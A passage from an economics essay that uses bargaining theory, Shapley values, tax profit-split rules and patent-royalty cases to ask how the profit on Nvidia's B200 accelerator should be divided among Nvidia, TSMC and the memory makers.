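(*x* − 60)(100 − *x*).

It is zero when *x* is 60 or 100 and highest halfway between, at 80. T therefore gets 80 and N gets 20, so that each gains 20 from the deal. If neither firm has a fallback, they split the 100 evenly. In general, with fallbacks *d*ₜ for T and *d*ₙ for N, T receives

½(100 + *d*ₜ − *d*ₙ).

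A foundry that finds a customer worth one dollar more would get 50 cents more from its existing customer without switching.

However, T's fallback is 60 only if R is willing to work for nothing. If R would demand half of what it and T create together, T's fallback is 30, and the division is 65 for T and 35 for N. In other bargaining theories, the fallback is only a minimum that N has to match, so T gets exactly 60 with a fallback of 60 and the even split of 50 with a fallback of 30. T's share can therefore be anywhere from 50 to 80, depending on the theory and on what R would demand in a deal that never takes place.

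The even split also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a firm however much it already has. Suppose this is true of N, but T's satisfaction grows only with the square root of its income, which makes T more afraid of ending up with nothing. With no fallbacks, Nash's solution then gives T 33 and N 67. A foundry that is nervous about idle factories, as C.C. Wei says TSMC is, would accept a smaller share than an equally essential designer without that worry.

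Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions also leads to a single solution. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most satisfaction it could have had. The nervous foundry gets 38 under this rule, instead of 33 under Nash's. When each extra dollar is worth the same to a side as the last, and this is true of both sides, the two rules give the same division, so the choice between them matters less here than the fallbacks.

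### Giving the foundry a rival

Now suppose T faces competition from a second foundry, U, which can create 30 with N but nothing with R. Each foundry has room for one designer, and each designer can use only one foundry at a time. The best arrangement is still for N to work with T, so the total remains 100. The table also includes a version of U that creates 40 with N.

| | N and T only | With R | With R and U (30) | With R and U (40) |
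|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added value of N | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Added value of T | 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Core, amount for T | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 | 60 to 70 | 60 |
| Shapley value of N | 50 | 30 | 35 | 37 |
| Shapley value of T | 50 | 60 | 50 | 47 |
| Nash bargaining, N | 50 | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Nash bargaining, T | 50 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

The two rivals receive the remainder under the Shapley value and nothing in the core. In the Nash figures, the fallback for N or T is the full amount it could create with a rival.

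A second foundry less than half as good as T reduces T's share by between 10 and 15 points and narrows the core from a range of 40 points to 10. When U can create 40, the core is a single division. If U can create more than 40, it would be better for N to work with U and R with T, because the two pairs would together create more than 100.

Samsung or Intel could therefore change TSMC's share of the profit without winning Nvidia's main business, as long as Nvidia could credibly move its designs to one of them. But an alternative that Nvidia couldn't use in practice should not count. If moving to another foundry would take several years, the value of Nvidia's fallback in this year's negotiations is close to zero.

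Shapley also examined what happens when the numbers on the two sides change, using a market for gloves. Some traders own a left glove and others a right glove, and a pair sells for $1. Single gloves are worthless. If left gloves stand for foundries and right gloves for designers, each side made up of identical firms, the results are:

| Foundries | Designers | Shapley value of each foundry | Shapley value of each designer |
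|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | $0.67 | $0.17 |
| 1 | 4 | $0.80 | $0.05 |
| 7 | 8 | $0.61 | $0.34 |
| 8 | 8 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

With seven foundries and eight designers, the core gives the foundries all the profit, because one designer is always left over and will undercut the rest. The Shapley value still gives each designer 34 cents. Shapley defended this by pointing out that two designers could withdraw from the market, with or without payment from the others, which would make designers the scarce side. The firms would then form only six pairs instead of seven, so withdrawing would reduce total profit, but the threat could raise the price that designers get.

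His model of a landlord and peasants is closer to the problem of limited capacity. The landlord owns the only field, and the size of the crop depends on how many peasants work on it. Suppose the landlord is instead a foundry with ten chip designers as possible customers, any three of which could fill its factory. The first three to join each add a third of the surplus, and the others add nothing. The foundry's Shapley value is then 82% of the surplus, and each designer's is just under 2%. Under full competition the foundry would take 100%, as in the earlier example of ten designers bidding for parts.

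The two measures disagree mainly when there are few players. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, proved that with a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually, the core under certain conditions contains only one division, the Shapley value. The theorem is of little use for accelerators, which come from one leading foundry, three memory makers and a handful of designers.

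### How many firms to count

If N and T have no rivals and a memory maker, M, is just as essential, each firm's added value is 100, for a total of 300. The core contains every possible division, since no firm or pair of firms can earn anything without the rest. The Shapley value gives each firm 33, so N's share falls from 50 even though N does nothing differently.

There is no obvious place to stop counting suppliers. Adding ASML lowers each share to 25, and adding Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in ASML's lithography machines, lowers it to 20. Designers therefore have an incentive to argue for counting few suppliers, while each supplier has an incentive to argue for its own inclusion.

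Firms could also change their shares by reorganizing. If T and M merged, they would receive 50 together instead of 67. If N instead split its chip design and software into separate companies, both essential, the total would be divided four ways and those two would receive 50 together, up from 33. TSMC makes the logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging, and it is unclear whether that should count as one contribution or two. Because the shares depend on the number of legal entities, they are hard to accept as a measure of what each firm contributes.

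The core is much less sensitive to this, at least for the designer. Bring back R, which creates 60 with T and M:

| | T and M as one firm | T and M as separate firms |
|---|---|---|
| Core, amount for N | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Core, T and M together | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
| Shapley value of N | 30 | 18 |
| Shapley value of T and M together | 60 | 77 |
| Shapley value of R | 10 | 5 |

N's limit of 40 depends only on how well the others could do with R, so it would be the same with ten essential suppliers. But the core doesn't determine how T and M should divide their part, and it leaves more undetermined as the number of essential firms grows.

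When memory makers have spare capacity, they are also essential only as a group. With one designer, one foundry and three identical memory makers, any of which could supply all the memory, the Shapley value gives the three a total of 10 and the core gives them nothing. If the three merged, their Shapley value would be 33. A shortage has a similar effect, because the designer then needs all three.

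#### Suppliers further back

One way to deal with ASML is to treat what it receives as a cost. This has some support from a property of the core that Serrano describes, called consistency. If some firms are paid what a division in the core gives them, and the remaining firms divide what is left but can still buy from the paid firms at those payments, then the remaining firms' original amounts are in the core of the smaller problem. The resource cost calculated earlier takes the same approach by leaving ASML's profit in the fabricators' costs. But this approach takes ASML's payment as given, so it can't help judge whether ASML earns too much.

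A firm's contribution also depends on the period being measured. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, TSMC could keep making B200s with the ones it already has, at least until they needed parts or repairs. ASML therefore contributes little to next month's chips but a great deal to those made in 2029. Nvidia's engineers have already finished designing the B200, so making another module requires almost no work from them. Nvidia is essential to next month's chips mainly because it owns the design and nobody else may sell it.

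For the same reason, it is difficult to include people who contributed in the past. Without the scientists who developed the transistor, there would be no chip and no surplus. They cannot withdraw their work now, so they have no influence on a negotiation, and a theory of bargaining can leave them out. A theory of who deserves credit would need another reason to exclude them.

Brandenburger and Stuart also include buyers in the chain. If a cloud company would have paid up to $50,000 for a B200 that cost it $35,000, it kept $15,000 of the value. The total value created was then about $47,100, not $32,100. Counting buyers lowers Nvidia's share of the surplus from 89% to about 61%, even though the chip's price and the profit on it stay the same.

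### Replaceability and effort

Added value, the core and the Shapley value use only the list of what each group of firms could create, while Nash bargaining uses the fallbacks and how much each side values extra money. All four measure how hard a firm is to replace, and a firm can become easier to replace while doing the same work. Suppose R improves its chip, so that it can create 90 with T instead of 60. N's added value drops from 40 to 10 and its Shapley value from 30 to 20, even though N's chip is as good as before.

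Serrano gives the example of a 100-seat parliament that decides by simple majority. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have 1 each. The party with 5 seats has a Shapley value of one third, the same as each of the large parties, because any two of these three parties can form a majority. The single-seat parties have a value of zero because their votes never change the result.

Shapley applied this to a group of small farmers who each contribute some land and some labor. Each farmer's share of the crop is approximately a weighted average of their shares of the land and the labor. Nearly all the weight goes to land if a few workers can produce most of the crop, and to labor if the crop stays small until almost everyone is working. Two people who work equally hard can therefore receive very different amounts, depending on whether labor is scarce.

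Costs that a firm has already paid are missing too. Suppose T has to build a factory for 60 before it can negotiate with N, neither firm has a fallback, and together they create 100 before subtracting the cost of the factory. The project is worth doing because it leaves 40 after that cost. But once the factory is built, the firms split the 100 evenly, so N gains 50 and T loses 10. If T expects this, it will not build. To divide the 40 evenly, N would have to promise T 80 in advance. This is the hold-up problem again, this time with the foundry at risk.

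A formula can account for effort, but only with extra information. Kalai and Samet (1987) consider two players who can earn a profit only by working together. The ordinary Shapley value splits it evenly, even if one of them must work much harder. They study a version that also gives each player a weight. If T's weight is twice N's, T receives 67 and N receives 33. The weights cannot come from the list of what each group could create, so someone has to choose them on other grounds, such as hours worked, money spent or risk taken.

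## Rules for a fair split and the objections to them

People in the chip industry sometimes say what a firm deserves, but they seldom argue for it fully. In June 2024, C.C. Wei, TSMC's new chairman, told reporters he had complained to Jensen Huang that Nvidia's products were expensive. Wei agreed that they were valuable, "but I am thinking about showing [him] our value as well." According to TechSpot, Huang said at the Computex trade show that TSMC's prices were too low and that its financial results understated its contribution to the industry.

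### What Huang conceded

Huang accepted that TSMC was receiving less than its work was worth. He didn't say how much less, or that Nvidia was receiving too much. All of TSMC's customers could have been paying too little, and Nvidia could pass a higher wafer price on to its own buyers.

Huang also had little to lose by making the remark. He was endorsing a price increase that would hurt his competitors more than Nvidia, and praising a supplier whose capacity he needed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Supports C.C. Wei's Theory* (2024) cites industry sources who expected an increase to leave Nvidia's gross margin of 78% unaffected while lowering the margins of Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Nvidia's margin would in fact fall slightly. TSMC's charges make up about 35% of a B200's manufacturing cost, so a 10% increase would take 0.6 percentage points off an 82% margin. A designer with AMD's 54%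 margin and the same mix of costs would lose 1.6 points.

Wei also said he expected customers to share TSMC's higher costs, after Taiwan raised electricity prices that April. A request based on costs is limited by the increase TSMC can document, while one based on value has no such limit.

TSMC's gross margin has since risen from 53% to 66.4%, which would require a price increase of about 40% if costs had not changed. According to Central News Agency, Wei said in June 2026 that wafer prices are meant to recover the value TSMC deserves. Neither his remarks nor Huang's include a figure for that value or a way to calculate one.

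### Shares by technological contribution

Spelled out, the argument that Wei and Huang were hinting at has four steps:

1. Firms that make a product together should divide the profit in proportion to what each contributes.
2. Much of an accelerator's value comes from technology that only the fabricators have, such as TSMC's processes and the memory makers' methods of stacking HBM.
3. In 2025 the fabricators received 11% of the joint surplus on a B200.
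4. They contributed more than 11%, so they should have received more.

Wei and Huang were talking only about TSMC, and neither stated the first step as a general rule, so the complete argument is broader than what either man said.

The last step requires a measure of contribution, and different measures give different results. The Shapley value and the other game-theoretic measures depend on how hard a firm is to replace. Measuring engineering effort might favor Nvidia, whose operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in its October 2026 quarter, compared with about $3.6 billion for TSMC. Counting factories as well would favor TSMC.

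A supporter can reply that the argument doesn't need an exact figure, because almost any reasonable measure puts the fabricators' share above 11%. The earlier comparison with AMD's chips supports this. The reply is a fair argument for a larger share, but it doesn't give TSMC and the memory makers a specific amount to ask for.

#### Apple's iPod

A measure of contribution can easily become a measure of payment, as an older study of a consumer product shows. In *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?*, Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick (2007) traced the money in a video iPod that sold for $299. They started from a teardown report, in which analysts take a product apart and estimate the price of every component, and then multiplied the price of each major part by its supplier's gross margin.

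| Firm | What it supplied | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | The finished iPod, at wholesale | $224 | 36% | $80 |
| Toshiba | Hard drive | $73.39 | 26.5% | $19.45 |
| Toshiba-Matsushita | Display | $20.39 | 28.7% | $5.85 |
| Broadcom | Video chip | $8.36 | 52.5% | $4.39 |
| Samsung | Memory | $2.37 | 28.2% | $0.67 |
| Inventec | Assembly and testing | $3.70 | 3.0% | $0.11 |

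Apple received about 70% of the gross profit that the study traced to Apple and its suppliers, compared with Nvidia's 89% of the surplus on a B200. Either TSMC or LSI Logic made the chip that managed the iPod's functions, and earned about 70 cents on it.

The earlier estimate of the fabricators' profit on a B200 used the same method and has the same weakness. Toshiba also made memory chips and power plant equipment, so its company-wide margin may differ from its margin on hard drives. Two firms that made only hard drives had margins of 19% and 23%.

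The authors conclude that American companies working with foreign partners will earn profits "commensurate with the extra value they bring to the table." But they define the value a firm adds as its selling price minus the cost of the inputs it buys, and they use gross profit to estimate how much of that value it captures, so profit and value added can hardly differ. Inventec's 11 cents measures what it earned, not how much Apple depended on its work, and Apple could not have sold an unassembled iPod.

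In their later paper *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden rely less on contribution. They explain the division of profit partly by bargaining power and by appropriability, a firm's ability to stop others from copying its innovation. They also point to complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as a brand or a sales network. A strong brand might count as a contribution to the product, but bargaining power is harder to describe that way.

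An earlier version of the paper, from 2008, found that manufacturing had become a commodity and was no longer key to profiting from new electronic products. That still describes server assembly much better than chips and memory. SK hynix's operating margin rose from 47% to 80% in one year, and its technical contribution cannot have grown nearly that fast. If profit should follow contribution, the memory makers earned too little in 2025, too much in 2026, or both.

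### Shares by capital and risk

Fabricators can argue for a different rule, which divides profit in proportion to how much money each company has invested and its risk of losing that money. Fabricators invest far more than designers for each dollar of revenue, so under this rule they should receive a larger share.

Hutcheson makes a related argument in *TSMC's 60% Margin Quest*, written for the semiconductor research firm TechInsights. He imagines splitting a company that designs and manufactures its own chips into a designer and a foundry, which would divide the revenue according to an industry rule of thumb. He writes that the same split applies to gross profit, net profit, and sales and administrative costs, but is reversed for capital spending and research. For example, if the designer took 60% of the revenue, the foundry would have 40% of the revenue and 60% of the capital spending.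 Hutcheson concludes that TSMC needs a 60% gross margin to survive at the leading edge.

No fixed split of revenue can describe both Nvidia and AMD. Direct costs are 46% of AMD's revenue, given its gross margin of 54%, but 18% of Nvidia's revenue from a B200. TSMC receives about 6% of the B200's price.

The 60% figure also looks too high beside the earlier estimate that TSMC's investors require a gross margin of about 27%, or 48% on harsher assumptions. The difference may come from growth. The earlier formula covers a return on the capital already in the business, but a foundry that pays for all its expansion out of profit needs more. If revenue grows at a rate *g*, each dollar of annual revenue takes *k* dollars of capital, operating expenses take a share *o* of revenue and the tax rate is *t*, then

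required gross margin = *o* + *gk* / (1 − *t*).

With 30% growth, a 20% tax rate and the earlier values of 1.3 for *k* and 7.8% for *o*, the result is 57%. At 10% growth it is 24%. Hutcheson's figure is therefore reasonable for a foundry that is growing very fast and doesn't borrow or sell new shares.

In that case, though, TSMC's customers pay for factories that its shareholders will own. A customer that lent the money would be repaid, and one that prepaid for wafers would receive them. TSMC's need for cash is a better argument for loans and prepayments than for a permanently larger share of the profit.

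More generally, the capital argument justifies only an ordinary return. On the earlier estimates, that return, including research and administration, takes about $5,200 of the $32,120 surplus on a B200. The firms don't need the other $27,000 or so to keep investing, so none of them can claim it as the cost of its capital.

The fabricators can answer that an "ordinary" return is easy to calculate in a good year, and that owners who bear the bad years have some claim to the profits of good ones. This argument is stronger for the memory makers than for TSMC, whose margins have stayed high. Nvidia can now make the same argument because of its commitments to suppliers.

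Splitting profit according to capital would also encourage waste. A foundry with poor yields needs more machines to make the same number of good chips, so this rule would give it more of the profit.

### Prices that the firms agreed to

A defender of the present division can avoid measuring anything:

1. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers are large, well-informed companies, and each could have refused the others' terms.
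2. When such companies agree on prices without force or fraud, the resulting division is fair.
3. They agreed on the present prices.
4. The present division is therefore fair, whatever the percentages are.

This is a familiar way of thinking about contracts, though Wei and Huang did not rely on it in 2024. Huang's remark even counts against it, since he said that a price Nvidia had agreed to was too low.

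The second step is doubtful. What a company agrees to depends on its alternatives, which can change for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Some companies have almost none. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (2015), a follow-up to the iPod research that covers the iPhone and iPad, found that Apple had the power to determine whether many of its suppliers succeeded or failed. Such a supplier agrees to Apple's price mostly because it has almost no alternative.

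A defender of the prices can accept all this and still call them fair. If fairness depends on how the firms reach an agreement, the same firms can fairly divide the profit differently in 2025 and 2026. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a fair share must reflect something about the firms themselves, and the two sides share no test that could settle the disagreement.

The defense works best for TSMC. On the company's July 2026 earnings call, Wei rejected the suggestion that it should use its dominant position to collect windfall margins (Chen, 2026, *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy, and why TSMC won't squeeze its customers*). TSMC is hard to describe as a victim of its customers when it could insist on more and declines because it expects to do better in the long run.

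### How tax authorities divide joint profit

Tax authorities often have to divide profit between companies that never bargained over it. When two companies in the same multinational group trade, the price determines which country taxes the profit, and the group can set that price however it likes. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tells tax authorities to use the arm's length price, meaning the price independent companies would have agreed on.

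The OECD's *Revised Guidance on the Application of the Transactional Profit Split Method* (2018) covers cases where no independent companies do anything comparable. The organization has since added it to its main guidelines on pricing within a corporate group. A profit split may be suitable if each company makes a "unique and valuable" contribution, if their work is too closely integrated to value separately, or if they share major risks. In one OECD example, which is close to the case of an accelerator, two companies each develop and manufacture one of the two key components that make up the finished product.

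The OECD describes two ways to make the split. In a contribution analysis, the tax authority divides the whole profit according to the relative value of each company's contribution. In a residual analysis, the authority first allocates to each company the market rate for its routine work, then divides the remaining profit according to the contributions that have no market rate.

Suppose Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers belonged to one group, and a tax authority treated the ordinary returns estimated earlier as the first stage for a B200:

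| | Nvidia | Fabricators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: ordinary returns | $3,600 | $1,600 | $5,200 |
| Second stage: what remains | Undecided | Undecided | $26,900 |

The first stage allocates only 16% of the surplus. To divide the rest, the authority still has to determine the relative value of Nvidia's designs and software, TSMC's processes and the memory makers' technology, which was the original problem.

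Profit could be split according to research spending, but the OECD attaches conditions. It warns against using costs when companies contribute different kinds of technology, unless cost reliably reflects value or can be adjusted for risk so that it does. Money spent early, when failure was more likely, should count for more than money spent later, and old spending needs to be converted to current values. All of these conditions would cause arguments over a B200, because TSMC developed the 5 nm family of processes well before Nvidia designed the chip.

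The authority might never apply a profit split, because the OECD considers it unlikely to be the best method when reliable prices from comparable independent deals are available. TSMC sells wafers to many unrelated designers, so an authority could value its work at the price those customers pay. Nvidia's design has no comparable price, and Nvidia would keep whatever remained after paying its suppliers. The profit would be divided much as it is now.

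The OECD would normally have the companies split losses the same way as profits. If the fabricators had received half of the profit from the H20, for example, they would also have borne half of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the chip. TSMC currently collects a set price for a wafer even if Nvidia cannot sell the chip.

None of this can show that the actual prices are unfair, because Nvidia and TSMC are independent companies and their prices automatically meet the arm's length test. The OECD assumes that independent companies would divide profit in proportion to their contributions, while Nash's theory of bargaining suggests that they would instead look at what each could earn without the deal. The low share that TSMC accepts fits neither account very well.

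### How American patent courts do it

US courts face a similar problem when a company uses someone else's patent without permission. They may award a reasonable royalty, which is the amount the two sides would have agreed to if they had negotiated. For years, many expert witnesses started by giving the patent owner 25% of the product's value, then adjusted that figure to fit the case.

The software company Uniloc used this rule against Microsoft over Product Activation, a feature that checks whether a copy of a program is licensed. Farella Braun + Martel's *The Federal Circuit Again Moves To Subject Damages In Patent Cases To Closer Scrutiny* describes how Uniloc's expert calculated the damages. The expert valued the feature at $10 a copy, took 25% of that, and decided that the facts of the case required no adjustment. At $2.50 a copy, the expert calculated that Microsoft owed $565 million.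 The jury awarded $388 million.

In January 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected the 25% rule as "fundamentally flawed," according to Finnegan's *Federal Circuit Rejects 25 Percent Rule of Thumb for Calculating Damages* (2011). The court objected that the figure had nothing to do with the case before it. Mondaq's *What Kind of Bag Holds a $19B Cat?* repeats the court's example that the rule gives the same rate for a portfolio of basic patents on hard drives as for a single patent on a small improvement to photographic film.

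Some experts had turned to Nash's bargaining theory instead. In VirnetX v. Cisco, which the same court decided in 2014, VirnetX also sought damages from Apple over FaceTime video calls. VirnetX's expert estimated the extra profit that Apple earned from the feature, assumed an even split, and then reduced VirnetX's share to 45% because Apple had more bargaining power. The court rejected this too. Nash proved that an even split follows from certain premises, and the expert had not shown that they held for Apple and VirnetX. The judges also worried that jurors who had heard "50-50" would hesitate to move far from it, even if the evidence supported a very different split.

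The court did approve of how the Nash method divides only the extra profit due to the patent, not the profit on the rest of the phone. For accelerators, this suggests measuring what a supplier's technology adds to the chip compared with the next best version available. TSMC's claim would then cover the gain from using it rather than Samsung, and Nvidia's would cover the gain from using its design rather than AMD's.

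Sidak (2015), in *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages*, responded to the VirnetX decision with a method for calculating the range within which the two sides could have agreed. On a B200, the fabricators and the firms that supply the board need about $4,500 to cover their costs and an ordinary return. Nvidia could pay up to about $31,400 and still earn an ordinary return. The actual manufacturing cost of $6,306 is 7% of the way from the bottom of this range to the top.

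The range assumes that neither side has an alternative, and this assumption favors Nvidia. If AMD would pay more than $4,500 for the same capacity, the bottom of the range rises, and the actual price is closer to the lowest price the fabricators would accept.

Patent judges have to award some amount, but they reject an unsupported 25% or 50% because they need evidence that will stand up in court. The objection to default figures applies outside court too, although nobody has to set a fair price for TSMC's wafers. The fact that there are two parties is a weak reason to split the profit evenly.

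### One B200 under five rules

The table divides the $32,120 joint surplus on a B200 that sells for $35,000. It treats the three memory makers as one firm.

| Rule | Nvidia | TSMC | Memory makers | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual division | $28,700 (89%) | $1,400 (4%) | $2,100 (6%) | 82% |
| Equal shares for Nvidia and TSMC | $15,000 (47%) | $15,000 (47%) | $2,100 (6%) | 43% |
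| Equal shares for all three | $10,700 (33%) | $10,700 (33%) | $10,700 (33%) | 31% |
| Shares by cost borne | $17,000 (53%) | $5,200 (16%) | $9,900 (31%) | 49% |
| Shares by capital tied up | $13,700 (43%) | $7,000 (22%) | $11,400 (36%) | 39% |

The actual division depends on bargaining positions and old contracts. Nvidia has good reason to prefer agreed prices as the standard of fairness, because every other rule in the table would cut its profit by roughly half or more.

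Under an equal split, each firm's share depends on which firms count as partners. The two-firm version treats the memory makers' present profit as an ordinary cost, so they keep it. Counting them together as a third partner lowers Nvidia's and TSMC's shares by $4,300 each. If SK hynix, Samsung and Micron counted separately, there would be five partners, and Nvidia would get $6,400.

Equal shares would also require large price changes. TSMC would have to charge Nvidia about seven times as much for dies and packaging in the two-firm version, and five times as much in the three-firm version. The memory makers would need an HBM price of about $51 per GB to get their third of the surplus. That is close to Bernstein's June 2026 forecast for HBM4, so a shortage could give them a roughly equal share even if nobody was aiming for a fair split.

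The row for cost borne counts each firm's own spending, including research and administration, but not what it pays to the other two. That comes to about $3,300 for Nvidia, $1,000 for TSMC and $1,900 for the memory makers. The result depends largely on how Nvidia's research is counted. With the earlier allowance for failed projects, Nvidia's share would rise from 53% to 68%. Nvidia could also argue that it risks its own money on parts it has to buy in advance. Counting its payments to suppliers as a cost would raise its share to 76%, but would count much of that money twice.

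Capital is also hard to estimate. The last row assumes about $5,600 of capital for each B200 at Nvidia, $2,900 at TSMC and $4,700 at the memory makers. These figures come from company-wide ratios of capital to revenue, so they partly reflect the prices in dispute. If the fabricators need $2 of capital for each dollar of revenue, rather than $1.30, Nvidia's share drops from 43% to 33%.

All five rules leave every firm with more than its ordinary return on a B200, so the need to keep the firms in business doesn't favor one rule over another, at least for a chip that sells this well. But a designer with few sales, with the $20,000 of research per module calculated earlier, would lose $9,300 on each module if the same surplus were split into equal thirds. A rule that looks generous to suppliers could therefore keep new designers out of the market and protect Nvidia from competition.

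### What buyers are owed

All the rules above divide money that came from the buyer. Someone could object that the sellers have started in the wrong place:

1. A B200 sells for about 12 times its resource cost.
2. Part of that gap exists only because capacity is short and buyers have few good alternatives.
3. Sellers cannot make an excessive price fair by dividing the proceeds fairly among themselves.
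4. What buyers should pay therefore comes first, and the sellers' shares come second.

Someone could make this argument, but Wei, Huang and the authors above have not. It doesn't assume that every high price is wrong, since some of the gap pays for research that buyers would be worse off without.

Most buyers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and it isn't obvious why their shareholders deserve the money more than Nvidia's do. During a shortage, these companies would also keep most of any price cut instead of passing it on to their customers.

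A defender of the buyers could complain about supply instead of price, arguing that firms that control scarce capacity owe their customers a serious effort to expand it, and that a high price is objectionable mainly when the seller is holding back output. Wei seems to accept at least part of this. After TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, he said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). But he added that TSMC was itself short of advanced equipment, and that the equipment makers blamed shortages of their own components. Equipment supply limits how fast a fabricator can expand, so a duty to expand would give buyers very little in the short run.

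People who never buy an accelerator may have a better complaint. Wei expected PC makers to deal with the memory shortage by putting less memory in their machines. Their customers get a worse computer because AI companies outbid PC makers for the same production capacity. No division of profit between Nvidia and its suppliers would compensate those customers.

The sellers' percentage shares of the surplus also depend on the price. If Nvidia halved the price of a B200 to $17,500 and paid its suppliers the same as before, the fabricators' share would rise from 11% to 23%. The fabricators would receive the same amount of money, and the buyer would save $17,500.
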